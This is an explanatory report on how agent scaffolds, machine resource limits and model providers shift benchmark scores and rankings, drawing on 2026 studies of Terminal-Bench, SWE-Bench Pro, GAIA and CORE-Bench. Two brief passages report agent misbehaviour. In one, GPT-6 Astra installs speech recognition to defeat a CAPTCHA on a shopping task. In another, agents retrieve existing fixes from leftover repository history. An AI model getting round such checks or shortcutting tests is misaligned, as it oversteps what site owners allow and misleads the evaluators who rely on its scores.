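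The team built its own scaffold, Terminus-2, and offers it as a neutral way to compare models. Its only tool is a terminal session that stays open while the model sends it keystrokes. Unlike in mini-SWE-agent, a change of directory carries over to later commands, and the model can scroll through output or use the arrow keys in a menu. The scaffold runs outside the task's container.

According to Harbor's *Terminus-2*, the scaffold pauses when fewer than 8,000 tokens of the context window remain free and requests a summary of the history. It then makes a second request, with only the summary, for questions about important missing information, and a third, with the full history, for the answers. The model continues with the summary and the answers. Terminus-2 allows a million turns by default, so the practical limit is usually time.

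To enter the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, developers run their agent five times on each task. The leaderboard lists some models twice, once in the Terminus-2 scaffold and once in the model developer's own scaffold.

The organizers have had to repair the environments several times. Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 of the 89 tasks for version 2.1. Nine relied on websites, software packages or other outside resources that had changed since the team built the benchmark, and eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid solution. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1% from the revision with the same model and scaffold. Agents still have open internet access in version 3.0, so outside changes can affect the tasks again.

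Version 3.0 introduced a numbering rule for such repairs. The first number changes when the tasks or machines change, and old results then need a new run. The second number changes when only the scoring changes, so evaluators can regrade saved work.

### Processors and memory

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* began with Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores that didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container problems, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

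The cause was how Anthropic enforced the benchmark's recommended memory and processor figures. Container software has one setting for the resources it reserves and another for the level of use at which it stops the container. Anthropic set both to the recommended figure, so a brief rise in memory use could end an attempt. The service that hosts the official leaderboard allowed such rises.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. Up to the threefold setting, the score changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. From the threefold setting to no limit, the score rose by almost 4 points while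 errors fell by only 1.6 percentage points. The total gain from strict enforcement to no limit was 6 points.

The extra memory made new solutions possible. One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which under strict limits uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need very little memory, so giving every model the same small machine still favours them. The 6 points measure how far one model's score can move between machines, and Anthropic doesn't report whether any two models swapped ranks. The effect had the same direction for other Claude models but varied in size, and Anthropic had not rigorously tested other companies' models.

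The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic varied memory on 227 tasks, with ten attempts at each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found that removing both the memory and time limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0 raised scores by 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that had repeatedly run out of time.

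Anthropic recommends that evaluators publish both the reserved amount and the hard limit, and set them far enough apart to prevent accidental crashes but close enough that scores at the two settings differ only by chance. Until they do, it advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points. Terminal-Bench 4.0 adopted the method. Its organizers first ran the tasks with ample resources, then chose settings that didn't affect the scores. They now allow eight hours for every task, a limit the leading models rarely or never reach.

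Failures outside the agent's control remain common in large evaluations. *Benchmarks as Software* set aside roughly 27% of its Terminal-Bench attempts because of problems such as crashed sandboxes, failed logins and interruptions at the model provider. Counting these attempts as wrong answers would most reduce the scores of models with the least reliable providers.

### The company that serves the model

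Many companies sell access to the same open models. Epoch AI ran several of these models on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, changing only the provider, and averaged four runs for each. Scores differed between providers for every model.

Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or truncated answers. Some advertised a longer maximum answer than they delivered. The reasoning-effort setting for the open model GPT-OSS didn't reach Amazon's service through the intermediary OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. The recently released GLM-4.6 fared worse than the more established Qwen3, which is a problem for evaluators who want to test new models as soon as they appear.

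Epoch retried a failed request up to three times and then counted it as a wrong answer. In its regular evaluations, it nearly always resolves such errors before publishing a score, so the differences here are larger than a careful evaluator would publish. Chance also contributes to the differences, since GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for GPT-OSS, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

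Agents are more exposed to unreliable providers because they make many calls per task. If 1% of calls fail and the scaffold doesn't retry them, an attempt with 50 calls has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of at least one failure.

The format of the requests also affects scores. Epoch cites MiniMax's report that its model scored 23 points higher on TAU-bench through the company's own interface than through the standard one, which most providers copy from OpenAI. OpenAI reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Sending every model the same kind of request is convenient but can put some at a disadvantage.

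### A complete set-up

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, publishes a dashboard that compares leading models. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents how it runs one of the benchmarks:

| Part of the set-up | CAIS's choice |
|---|---|
| Tasks | all 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro |
| Evaluation harness | Harbor, with CAIS's own corrections |
| Scaffold | Terminus-2 for every model |
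| Machine | a separate container per task, with 8 processors and 16 GB of memory |
| Time for the agent | 100 minutes per task |
| Time for the tests | 100 minutes per task |

The container images take up 2.3 terabytes. CAIS allows 30 minutes to build each one and deletes containers, images and networks after every batch, partly to keep tasks from affecting each other. Agents had been able to find existing fixes through leftover repository history and open network access, so CAIS closed off both. When the coding-tool company Cursor did much the same, Claude Opus 4.8's score on this benchmark fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

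The configuration sets no token or dollar limit, so a model's price can't shorten its attempts, though a slow provider can. CAIS also doesn't specify whether the 16 GB is reserved, a hard limit or both, the distinction behind Anthropic's crashes.

To check its set-up, CAIS ran three GPT-5.4 models in Codex and compared the results with OpenAI's. The models scored higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, but CAIS's Codex scores were lower than OpenAI's by 3.0 points for GPT-5.4, 3.7 for mini and 0.3 for nano. A score near 50% on 731 tasks can vary between runs with a standard error of up to 1.8 points, so chance could explain these gaps, but so could a different machine or time limit.

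## Do model rankings change when the scaffold changes?

The three GPT-5.4 models that CAIS tested all scored higher in Codex than in Terminus-2. If every model gained equally from such a change, the ranking would be the same in any scaffold. In 2026 several research groups tested whether rankings change by running the same models on the same tasks in several scaffolds.

### Three kinds of effect

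In the formula B = μ + m + s + i, the lead of model P over model Q in scaffold S is

(m_P − m_Q) + (i_PS − i_QS)

If models P and Q suit every scaffold equally well, P's lead over Q stays the same. The lead is larger on a scaffold that suits P better than Q, and the order reverses on one that suits Q better by enough to outweigh the difference between the models.

All three cases occur in *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), which tested ten models on 274 work tasks, from updating business records to repairing software, in each of seven scaffolds. A program checks the finished files and gives partial credit, so the scores below are averages out of 100.

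| What changes | Models | In one scaffold | In another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores, but hardly the gap | GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra | 71.6 and 68.5 (Claude Code) | 66.5 and 64.2 (Nanobot) |
| The gap | GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B | 71.0 and 65.1 (OpenCode) | 71.5 and 25.9 (Goose) |
| The order | Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.5 and 66.2 (OpenCode) | 60.0 and 64.8 (Claude Code) |

Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. These ranges alone don't show whether the models' ranking changed. The gap between the two models would have changed by only 4 points if they shared the same best and worst scaffolds, but by 26 if each model's best scaffold was the other's worst.

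### Claude Opus 5 against GPT-6 Astra

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in four scaffolds that accept any model: OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness (DSH), PI and openJiuwen. They also ran GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code. Every pairing attempted 120 general tasks at the command line (TUA-Bench), 99 professional workflows (ALE-CLI) and the 63 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4 that don't need a high-end graphics processor. That makes 66 configurations and 6,204 scored rollouts. On Terminal-Bench 4 the models solved the following numbers of tasks:

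| Model | OpenHands | DSH | PI | openJiuwen | Native scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 35 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | – |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | – |

Claude leads GPT by 7.94 percentage points in OpenHands and trails it by 30.16 in PI. The study counts only one run per task, so some of this could be chance. For two independent samples of 63 tasks, with solve rates p and q, the standard error of the difference is

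√[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / 63]

This gives a standard error of about 9 points for the gap in OpenHands and 8.5 for the gap in PI. Claude's lead in OpenHands is smaller than one standard error, so the two models may be equally good there. GPT's lead in PI is more than three standard errors. The gap changed by 38 points between the two scaffolds, with a standard error of about 12. These results are good evidence that the gap depends on the scaffold, but weak evidence that the order reverses, because that would require Claude to be truly ahead in OpenHands.

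The calculation is rough. It uses the formula for independent samples, but all the models attempted the same tasks, which usually makes a comparison more precise. The 38-point shift is also the largest among many possible pairs of models and scaffolds in the table, and the largest of many noisy differences tends to be an overestimate. On the other two benchmarks, Claude also does best relative to GPT in OpenHands and worst in PI, but the gap moves less, by 11.4 points on TUA-Bench and 7.5 on ALE-CLI. The direction of the effect therefore seems reliable, but its typical size is probably less than 38 points.

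### Firmer reversals

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence, with four runs per task for every pairing of four models and four scaffolds. On the 75 tasks of LOCA-Bench, which tests planning over long inputs, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 29.0% of attempts in the PI scaffold, 16 points more than MiniMax M3 (12.7%). In Codex, MiniMax led by 36 points, with 87.0% to DeepSeek's 50.7%. Even if the four attempts at a task carried no more information than one, the standard errors of these gaps would be about 7 points, so both leads probably reflect real differences.

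The same study shows that a scaffold which suits a model on one benchmark may not suit it on another. On 45 SWE-bench tasks, Codex was MiniMax's worst scaffold instead of its best. MiniMax led DeepSeek by 30.6 points in OpenCode but trailed it by 5.6 in Codex. Li and colleagues also found that the best scaffold for four of their five models varied by benchmark. The fifth, Kimi K3, did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks.

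Other reported reversals are less certain. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases about banks' rules of conduct. A small Qwen model had the highest compliance rate of the four in a scaffold with a reviewing step (93.6%) and the lowest in one where it had to search for the rules (82.1%). However, the confidence intervals of models ranked next to each other overlap, and the test for an interaction between model and scaffold gave p = 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The study presents the rank changes as a warning against relying on one scaffold.

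### Why a scaffold suits one model better than another

To explain their scores, Li and colleagues compared pairs of transcripts in which the same model attempted the same task in different scaffolds. In ten pairs from Terminal-Bench 4, they found 192 points where the agent responded to a visible error. The model initiated 180 of these responses. Diagnoses and targeted fixes solved the problem in 116 of 133 cases. The models could usually repair an error that was visible to them, so success depended heavily on whether the scaffold reported it.

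PI's shell has no default timeout, and 34 runs in PI ended with the agent waiting for a command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra rarely had this problem, because it set its own time limits on more than half of its shell commands in PI. Kimi K3 did have it, for example in a task that required moving text in an image. Kimi started the image editor GIMP without the instruction to quit, so GIMP waited indefinitely for input. In PI, the run hung until the task's 40-minute limit. In openJiuwen, Kimi made the same mistake, but the shell stopped waiting after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the missing instruction, found that GIMP had already written the image, checked it and passed, all within 11 minutes of starting the task.

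OpenHands has a safeguard that ends a run when the model keeps repeating the same failing action. This happened in 55 runs, and only one of them scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, the model was Kimi, which kept sending an edit command without the text to insert. In one task, Kimi had finished its design but written no code when OpenHands stopped it, and the same design passed in PI and openJiuwen. Kimi did not make this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

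Scaffolds also handle interrupted replies differently. When a reply reaches the maximum length, PI ends the run, while openJiuwen keeps the unfinished reasoning and asks the model to continue. It did this in 100 runs, 48 of which scored above zero. Dropped connections to the model's provider cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in PI on Terminal-Bench 4, and the study counts these as failures. Kimi's seven solved tasks in PI are therefore weak evidence of how well it can program.

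Kimi's advantage in openJiuwen is unlikely to be due to chance on a few tasks. Compared with Kimi's next-best scaffold on each benchmark, openJiuwen did better on 55 tasks, worse on 27 and equally well on 200. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because Li and colleagues had to build their openJiuwen agent from a framework and, on two of the benchmarks, had it tell the model before every call how much time was left. But Kimi also led by 6.9 points on ALE-CLI, where the agent didn't show the time left.

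Feedback can also reach a model in a form it doesn't use, or not reach it at all. In *Harness-Bench*, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Across 261 Goose transcripts, it made 69 calls to tools that Goose doesn't have, and 68 of them were attempts to read a file with `read` or `read_file`. Qwen made no such mistakes in OpenCode, which has a `read` tool, and other models in Goose read the files through the shell. In 38 of 237 transcripts with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Nanobot shortened the history by replacing a tool's output with a notice before the model had seen it. In one of these runs, the model kept rereading small parts of the source code and made its first change only at request 46.

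Most of these causes are default settings that a developer could change quickly. If a new release of PI added a timeout, or a new release of OpenHands gave a clearer warning before stopping a run, the same models might rank differently.

A higher score in one scaffold doesn't always mean better behaviour. On a shopping task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, and in three scaffolds it stopped and asked the user to solve it. PI and DSH then ended the run with a score of zero. openJiuwen automatically prompted the model to continue, and the model installed speech recognition software, solved the audio version of the CAPTCHA and completed the task. This earned a higher score, although many companies would prefer an agent that stops.

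### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

In tests by Yao and colleagues, stronger models tended to be less sensitive to the scaffold. They measured sensitivity as the standard deviation of each model's seven average scores. It ranged from 1.4 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 14.6 for Qwen3.8-27B, the weakest model overall. The rank correlation between a model's average score and its sensitivity was −0.76. Epoch AI also concludes that scaffolds matter most for weaker models.

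The two weakest models, Qwen and Gemma, account for much of that correlation. It weakens to −0.67 without Qwen and to −0.52 without both. With only eight models left, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. The correlation also disappeared (+0.16) when Yao and colleagues counted only tasks on which an agent met every requirement. By that stricter measure, GLM-5.3 completed 35.8% of tasks in OpenCode and 22.3% in Codex, a larger difference than in its average score.

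The scores of very small models can depend heavily on the scaffold. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) describe a scaffold for models that run on a laptop, which they tested on their own tasks. A Gemma model of about 2 billion parameters scored 0.82 out of 1 in their scaffold and 0.27 in the best of three others. Of the 54 runs in the other scaffolds, 53 stopped within two minutes, although the model had at least ninety minutes. The Mingbird scaffold checks whether the required files exist and keeps running if they don't. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested models of up to 4.7 billion parameters in five scaffolds. Even at the largest size, the other four scaffolds scored 0.08 to 0.82 below the best.

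For large models, the most careful test contradicts the idea. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered the prediction that stronger models would vary less before collecting any data. The study ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. All three scaffolds ran in Inspect, with the models' reasoning modes switched off. The first was Inspect's standard ReAct agent for the benchmark. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that checked the answer. The third had the model write a complete plan and then carry it out. On the 86 harder questions, accuracy was as follows:

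| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |

A different model leads on each of the three scaffolds, but Sonnet is always fourth and Haiku last. Opus, the strongest of the three Claude models, varies the most across scaffolds, by 28 points, and gains the most from the more elaborate ones. On the 53 easier questions, however, stronger models varied less, as predicted, with ranges of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. A statistical test found that the effect of the scaffold differed between models (p < 0.0001).

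The 28-point figure is an uncertain measure of the effect of scaffold design for two reasons. First, the table leaves out attempts that failed because of a fault between Anthropic's service and its software library, nearly all of them in the second and third scaffolds. If these count as wrong answers, Opus's range falls to 14 points and GPT-5.5 leads in two of the three scaffolds. Leaving them out could also bias the scores if the fault was more common on hard questions. The second problem is that the ReAct agent had a full web browser, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor. Between those two scaffolds, which share the same tools, Opus's score differs by only about one point, but Haiku's differs by 26, so design alone can greatly affect some models' scores.

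How much a model's score changes with the scaffold may depend more on how hard the tasks are for that model than on its overall strength. If a model solves nearly every task in any scaffold, or almost none, changing the scaffold makes little difference to its score. Opus 4.7 already answered 83% of the easier GAIA questions correctly with ReAct. On Terminal-Bench 4, the weakest of the five models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, varied by only 6 points across the four general scaffolds because it solved almost nothing in any of them. Claude Opus 5, which solved between a third and a half of the tasks on average, varied by 27 points. This would explain why neither "stronger models vary less" nor its opposite holds on every benchmark.

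### Why some studies find almost no effect

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks:

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% |

Qwen led under all three scaffolds, though the choice of scaffold changed its score by 2 points and MiniMax's by 8. Most of the differences between scaffolds were indistinguishable from zero.

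One reason Vats and Golev found small effects is that their three scaffolds were unusually alike. All three had nearly the same system prompt and the same written guides to debugging and testing, so they differed mainly in their tools and in how the run was managed. In contrast, Starace's scaffolds organized the work in three different ways, and Li and colleagues left each scaffold's prompt, tools and stopping rules mostly as its developers had set them.

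Having few runs also makes comparisons between scaffolds imprecise. With one attempt at each of 50 tasks, the 95% interval for Qwen's 2-point difference between Goose and OpenCode extends from 12 points in OpenCode's favour to 8 points in Goose's. A study of this size can easily miss an effect of 5 or 10 points, and noise can also create false reversals. In addition, the paper's two counts of solved tasks differ by one or two for some pairings, or as much as 4 points.

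Equal totals can also hide differences between tasks. The two models together passed 69% of attempts at writing programs from scratch in OpenHands and 38% in each of the other scaffolds. OpenHands lost that advantage on other kinds of task. A benchmark with more of these from-scratch tasks would have shown a larger effect.

The order of the models also held in *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which used longer tasks and more runs. The study gave agents between 2 and 12 hours to improve programs and machine-learning models, with three attempts at each of 36 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code kept the same order in Claude Code, in OpenCode and in each model's native scaffold. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus led GPT-5.5 by 0.076 in Claude Code, and moving to another scaffold raised GPT-5.5's average by at most 0.019. Kimi's average rose by up to 0.055, mostly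 through fewer bad runs, since its best result out of three hardly changed. The scaffold may have mattered less here because an agent with several hours and continual feedback on its score has many chances to recover from a scaffold's failings.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) also found little effect. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. On this measure, neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 did better than METR's own simpler scaffolds.

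The effect of the scaffold also depends on the type of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement is 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on Online Mind2Web, where HAL's Claude models did better in Browser-Use and most of its OpenAI models did better in SeeAct. Both estimates have wide margins of error. On Yao and colleagues' 26 tasks involving images and other media, Kimi K3 scored 28 in Codex and 73 in OpenClaw. On their 274 general tasks, its scores varied by less than 10 points across scaffolds.

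At the other extreme, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models in four configurations on sets of safety questions that need no tools, in 62,808 trials. A scaffold that split each question into parts caused about one extra failure in every 14 questions. According to Starace, the study found only small effects when the question format stayed the same.

Uncontrolled comparisons show larger differences between scaffolds than most of these experiments do. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analysed entries on the full SWE-bench leaderboard, where developers submit their own systems. For a typical model with entries in several scaffolds, the best and worst results were 15.6 points apart. In *Harness-Bench*, which controlled the conditions, nine of the ten models varied by 5 to 9.5 points. Some of the leaderboard's spread comes from causes other than the scaffold. One team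 submitted the same scaffold and model three times and solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* also fitted the formula without its interaction term to 20 of the leaderboard's scores, and it accounted for 98.9% of the variance. This is poor evidence that the interaction is small, meaning that scaffolds lift all models about equally. With ten scaffolds and seven models, the formula has 16 adjustable numbers to match 20 scores, which makes a close fit easy to get.

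### The same score at a different price

Changing the scaffold can greatly change token use even when it barely changes the score. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose (1.15 million versus 28,000 with Qwen). OpenCode took only slightly more turns, so nearly all of the difference came from using more tokens per turn.

That ratio is probably too high. Goose's figure is about 750 tokens per turn, which is hardly enough for the instructions and guides, let alone the re-sent history. Goose may therefore leave re-sent text out of its total, while the other two scaffolds include it. Re-sent text is also cheaper than new text, so using 40 times the tokens would cost less than 40 times as much.

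Li and colleagues calculated dollar costs from each model's prices and found smaller but still large differences between scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 38 tasks in PI at $4.66 per attempted task and 33 in DSH at $19.94. But PI was the more expensive scaffold for Claude Opus 5, which solved only 19 tasks there at $20.28 per task, compared with 36 in OpenHands at $12.93. The scaffold can thus affect a ranking by cost as much as a ranking by accuracy.

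### Large gaps and small ones

The ten models in *Harness-Bench* fall into three groups by their average score over seven scaffolds: GPT-5.6 Sol at the top, Gemma and Qwen at the bottom, and the other seven in between. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks first in six scaffolds and second in Nanobot. Gemma and Qwen average at least 8.5 points below each of the other eight models. They win only one of their 112 comparisons with those models (two models against eight in seven scaffolds), when Qwen beats Kimi K3 in Claude Code.

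The remaining seven models have averages within 2 points of one another, and none of their 21 pairs keeps the same order in all seven scaffolds. GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, ranks second of the ten models in Claude Code and seventh in OpenCode. Each model attempted each task only once in each scaffold, so chance would change the order of models this close together even if the scaffold had no effect.

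Yao and colleagues also tested whether matching scaffolds to models improves results. They used some of the tasks to choose the best scaffold for each model, then measured performance on the rest. Compared with using one scaffold for all ten models, this changed the average score by no more than 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.6 points. At least in average scores, then, much of the apparent fit between models and scaffolds didn't carry over to new tasks.

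Large gaps usually persisted across scaffolds in the other studies too. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were fourth and fifth in all four general scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 4, while the three models above them changed places. But a large gap in one scaffold can disappear or reverse in another. GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 21 points in Starace's ReAct agent but had no lead in the other two scaffolds once broken attempts were excluded. MiniMax M3 led DeepSeek V4 Flash by 36 points in Codex but trailed it in PI. Gaps of that size are safer to rely on when they appear in at least two quite different scaffolds. A gap like the 0.8 points between first and third place on Vals AI's bash-only table is too small to predict the order in any other scaffold.

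## Should models be compared in one common scaffold or each in its own?

Because the ranking of closely matched models can change with the scaffold, anyone who compares models has to decide which scaffold each one runs in. Evaluators follow four policies, which suit different questions:

| Policy | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One common scaffold for all models | Which model does better under the same conditions? | The scaffold may suit some models better than others |
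| Each model in its developer's scaffold | Which product should a customer choose? | The score doesn't separate the model from the scaffold, and many models have no native scaffold |
| The best scaffold found for each model, after equal effort | How dangerous could a model be in capable hands? | The score depends on how hard the evaluators searched |
| Several scaffolds for every model, with the spread reported | Does one model's lead depend on the scaffold? | The tests cost more, and the spread depends on which scaffolds the evaluators pick |

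### The case for each policy

CAIS runs every model in Terminus-2 because it considers a uniform set-up fairer than running each model in the scaffold its developer built. If a company releases a new model and a new version of its coding agent together, readers can't tell from that agent's scores which of the two improved. A common scaffold removes this problem and also covers open models that have no scaffold of their own. Zhang and colleagues accept the policy as valid but object that any standard scaffold contains design choices that interact with the models. Supporters can reply that a very simple scaffold contains fewer such choices, but a model's score in a very simple scaffold is weak evidence of the best it can do.

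*Scientist World* (2026), a test of AI agents as researchers, instead runs Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, and compares each model and its scaffold as a unit. This suits customers, who mostly buy the two together. It also avoids penalizing a model for being tested with tools it has never used. But if Claude in Claude Code beats GPT in Codex, the scaffold may be part of the reason.

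The policy also gives no clear instruction for models without a native scaffold. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, runs two GPT models in Codex and eight other models in Claude Code. Three of those eight are from Anthropic and five are from its competitors, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. If Claude Code suits Claude models better than others, it would raise their scores relative to these five. A model's native scaffold isn't always the best one for it, however. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, but GPT-6 Astra never did best in Codex.

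People who assess dangerous capabilities need the highest score a skilled team could get from a model, because an attacker can use any scaffold. A fair comparison then requires equal effort on each model. Developers already choose scaffolds to suit the benchmark. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek used its own scaffold for most coding benchmarks and mini-SWE-agent for DeepSWE, whose rules call for it. For the security benchmark SEC-Bench Pro, it chose Claude Code because of how that scaffold condenses long sessions.

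"Equal effort" is hard to define, since evaluators could count hours, dollars or the number of scaffolds they try. Picking the best of several scores also inflates the result. Suppose a model is equally good in every scaffold and each measured score has a random error of 2 points. The highest of five scores will then be about 2.3 points too high on average, and the highest of ten about 3.1 points. If a company tries ten scaffolds for its own model and one for an equally good competitor, its model will lead by about 3 points on average. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting the score on another. Even then, the result is a lower bound on the model's capability, because someone may later build a better scaffold.

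Running every model in several scaffolds shows directly how much the scaffold affects the score. *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can program the rules of video games, ran models in Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. Qwen-3.8-Max solved between 26.4% and 44.4% of the tasks, depending on the scaffold. A benchmark that used only one of these scaffolds could have reported either figure as the model's score.

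The extra runs don't have to be expensive. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each, and the final runs cost $216 in total. Moving from the most basic scaffold to the most elaborate raised the models' scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while models in the same scaffold differed by at most 5 points. The researchers made this result more likely by picking three models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and three scaffolds that differed greatly in how they handled errors and checked work. They also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds, but with only 100 tasks, gaps of 5 points or less could easily be due to chance.

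The spread depends on which scaffolds the evaluators include, and one poor scaffold can widen it for every model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed way to measure how different two scaffolds are. A full table of results is therefore more useful than an average, since readers can look up the scaffolds that matter to them.

### How CORE-Agent underrated Claude Opus 4.5

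HAL's team had used CORE-Agent as a common scaffold on CORE-Bench Hard, its benchmark for reproducing the results of scientific papers. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 19 of 45 tasks (42.2%) in CORE-Agent. A few days later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the model did far better in a scaffold built on Claude Code.

The team spent three days checking this, and Kapoor described the results in a post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. With the original automatic grading, Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in Claude Code, or 35 of 45 tasks. Carlini had also found faults in the grading. Some ranges of accepted answers were so narrow that tiny rounding differences counted as errors, and some questions had more than one valid reading. The score rose to 95.5% after the team reviewed the answers by hand, accepted the model's answers on eight affected tasks and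 removed another task because its dataset was no longer online.

The change of scaffold therefore accounts for 35.6 of the 53.3 points between the first score and the last, and the grading corrections for the other 17.7. This split is approximate because Princeton's leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives a hand-checked score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, and corrected grading might have raised the CORE-Agent score too. Comparing 77.8% with 42.2% is a better way to judge the scaffold, since both scores come from the same automatic grading. Kapoor notes that many of the faults had gone unnoticed because weaker agents rarely got far enough to trigger them. The best agents scored around 20% when the team created the benchmark.

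The leaderboard includes three other Claude models in both scaffolds. The table gives each model's best result in CORE-Agent, with automatic grading throughout:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |

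Opus 4.1 ranks first of the four models in CORE-Agent and last in Claude Code. Each score comes from one run on 45 tasks, so the standard error of each change is about 10 points. Opus 4.5's gain is much too large to be chance. Opus 4.1's loss could easily be chance, particularly as it scored only 42.2% in CORE-Agent at high reasoning effort. But the two changes differ by 44 points, about three standard errors, so Claude Code probably suits Opus 4.5 better than Opus 4.1.

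Kapoor suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may get in the way of stronger ones. Testing a strong model from another company could help separate these explanations. If the instructions are the problem, that model should also do better outside CORE-Agent. The leaderboard has only Claude models in Claude Code, so the question remains open.

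HAL's team planned its leaderboard assuming that models and scaffolds were loosely coupled, so that one scaffold could serve all models. After the rerun, Kapoor wrote that this might no longer be true and that the team was considering scaffolds matched to particular models.

### Terminus-2 against Codex

CAIS's check of its SWE-Bench Pro set-up provides a second case, with many more tasks. The table sets its scores beside the figures the developers published:

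| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | – | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | – | 53.4% |

On 731 tasks, the difference between two scores near 50% has a standard error of about 2.6 points. Chance could therefore explain GPT-5.4's 4.2-point gain in Codex, but not the gains of 12.4 points for mini and 14.7 for nano. Mini scores 12 points below the full model in Terminus-2 but only 4 points below it in Codex, so the Terminus-2 scores would mislead a customer who plans to use Codex and wants to save money. CAIS reports an even larger gap of 25 points for the older GPT-5.

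The results for Claude don't follow this pattern. Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points higher in Terminus-2 than in Anthropic's own evaluation, and Opus 4.5 scored almost the same in both. The 3.3-point gap could be due to chance, and the two evaluations probably differed in more than the scaffold, but there is no sign that Terminus-2 lowered either model's score.

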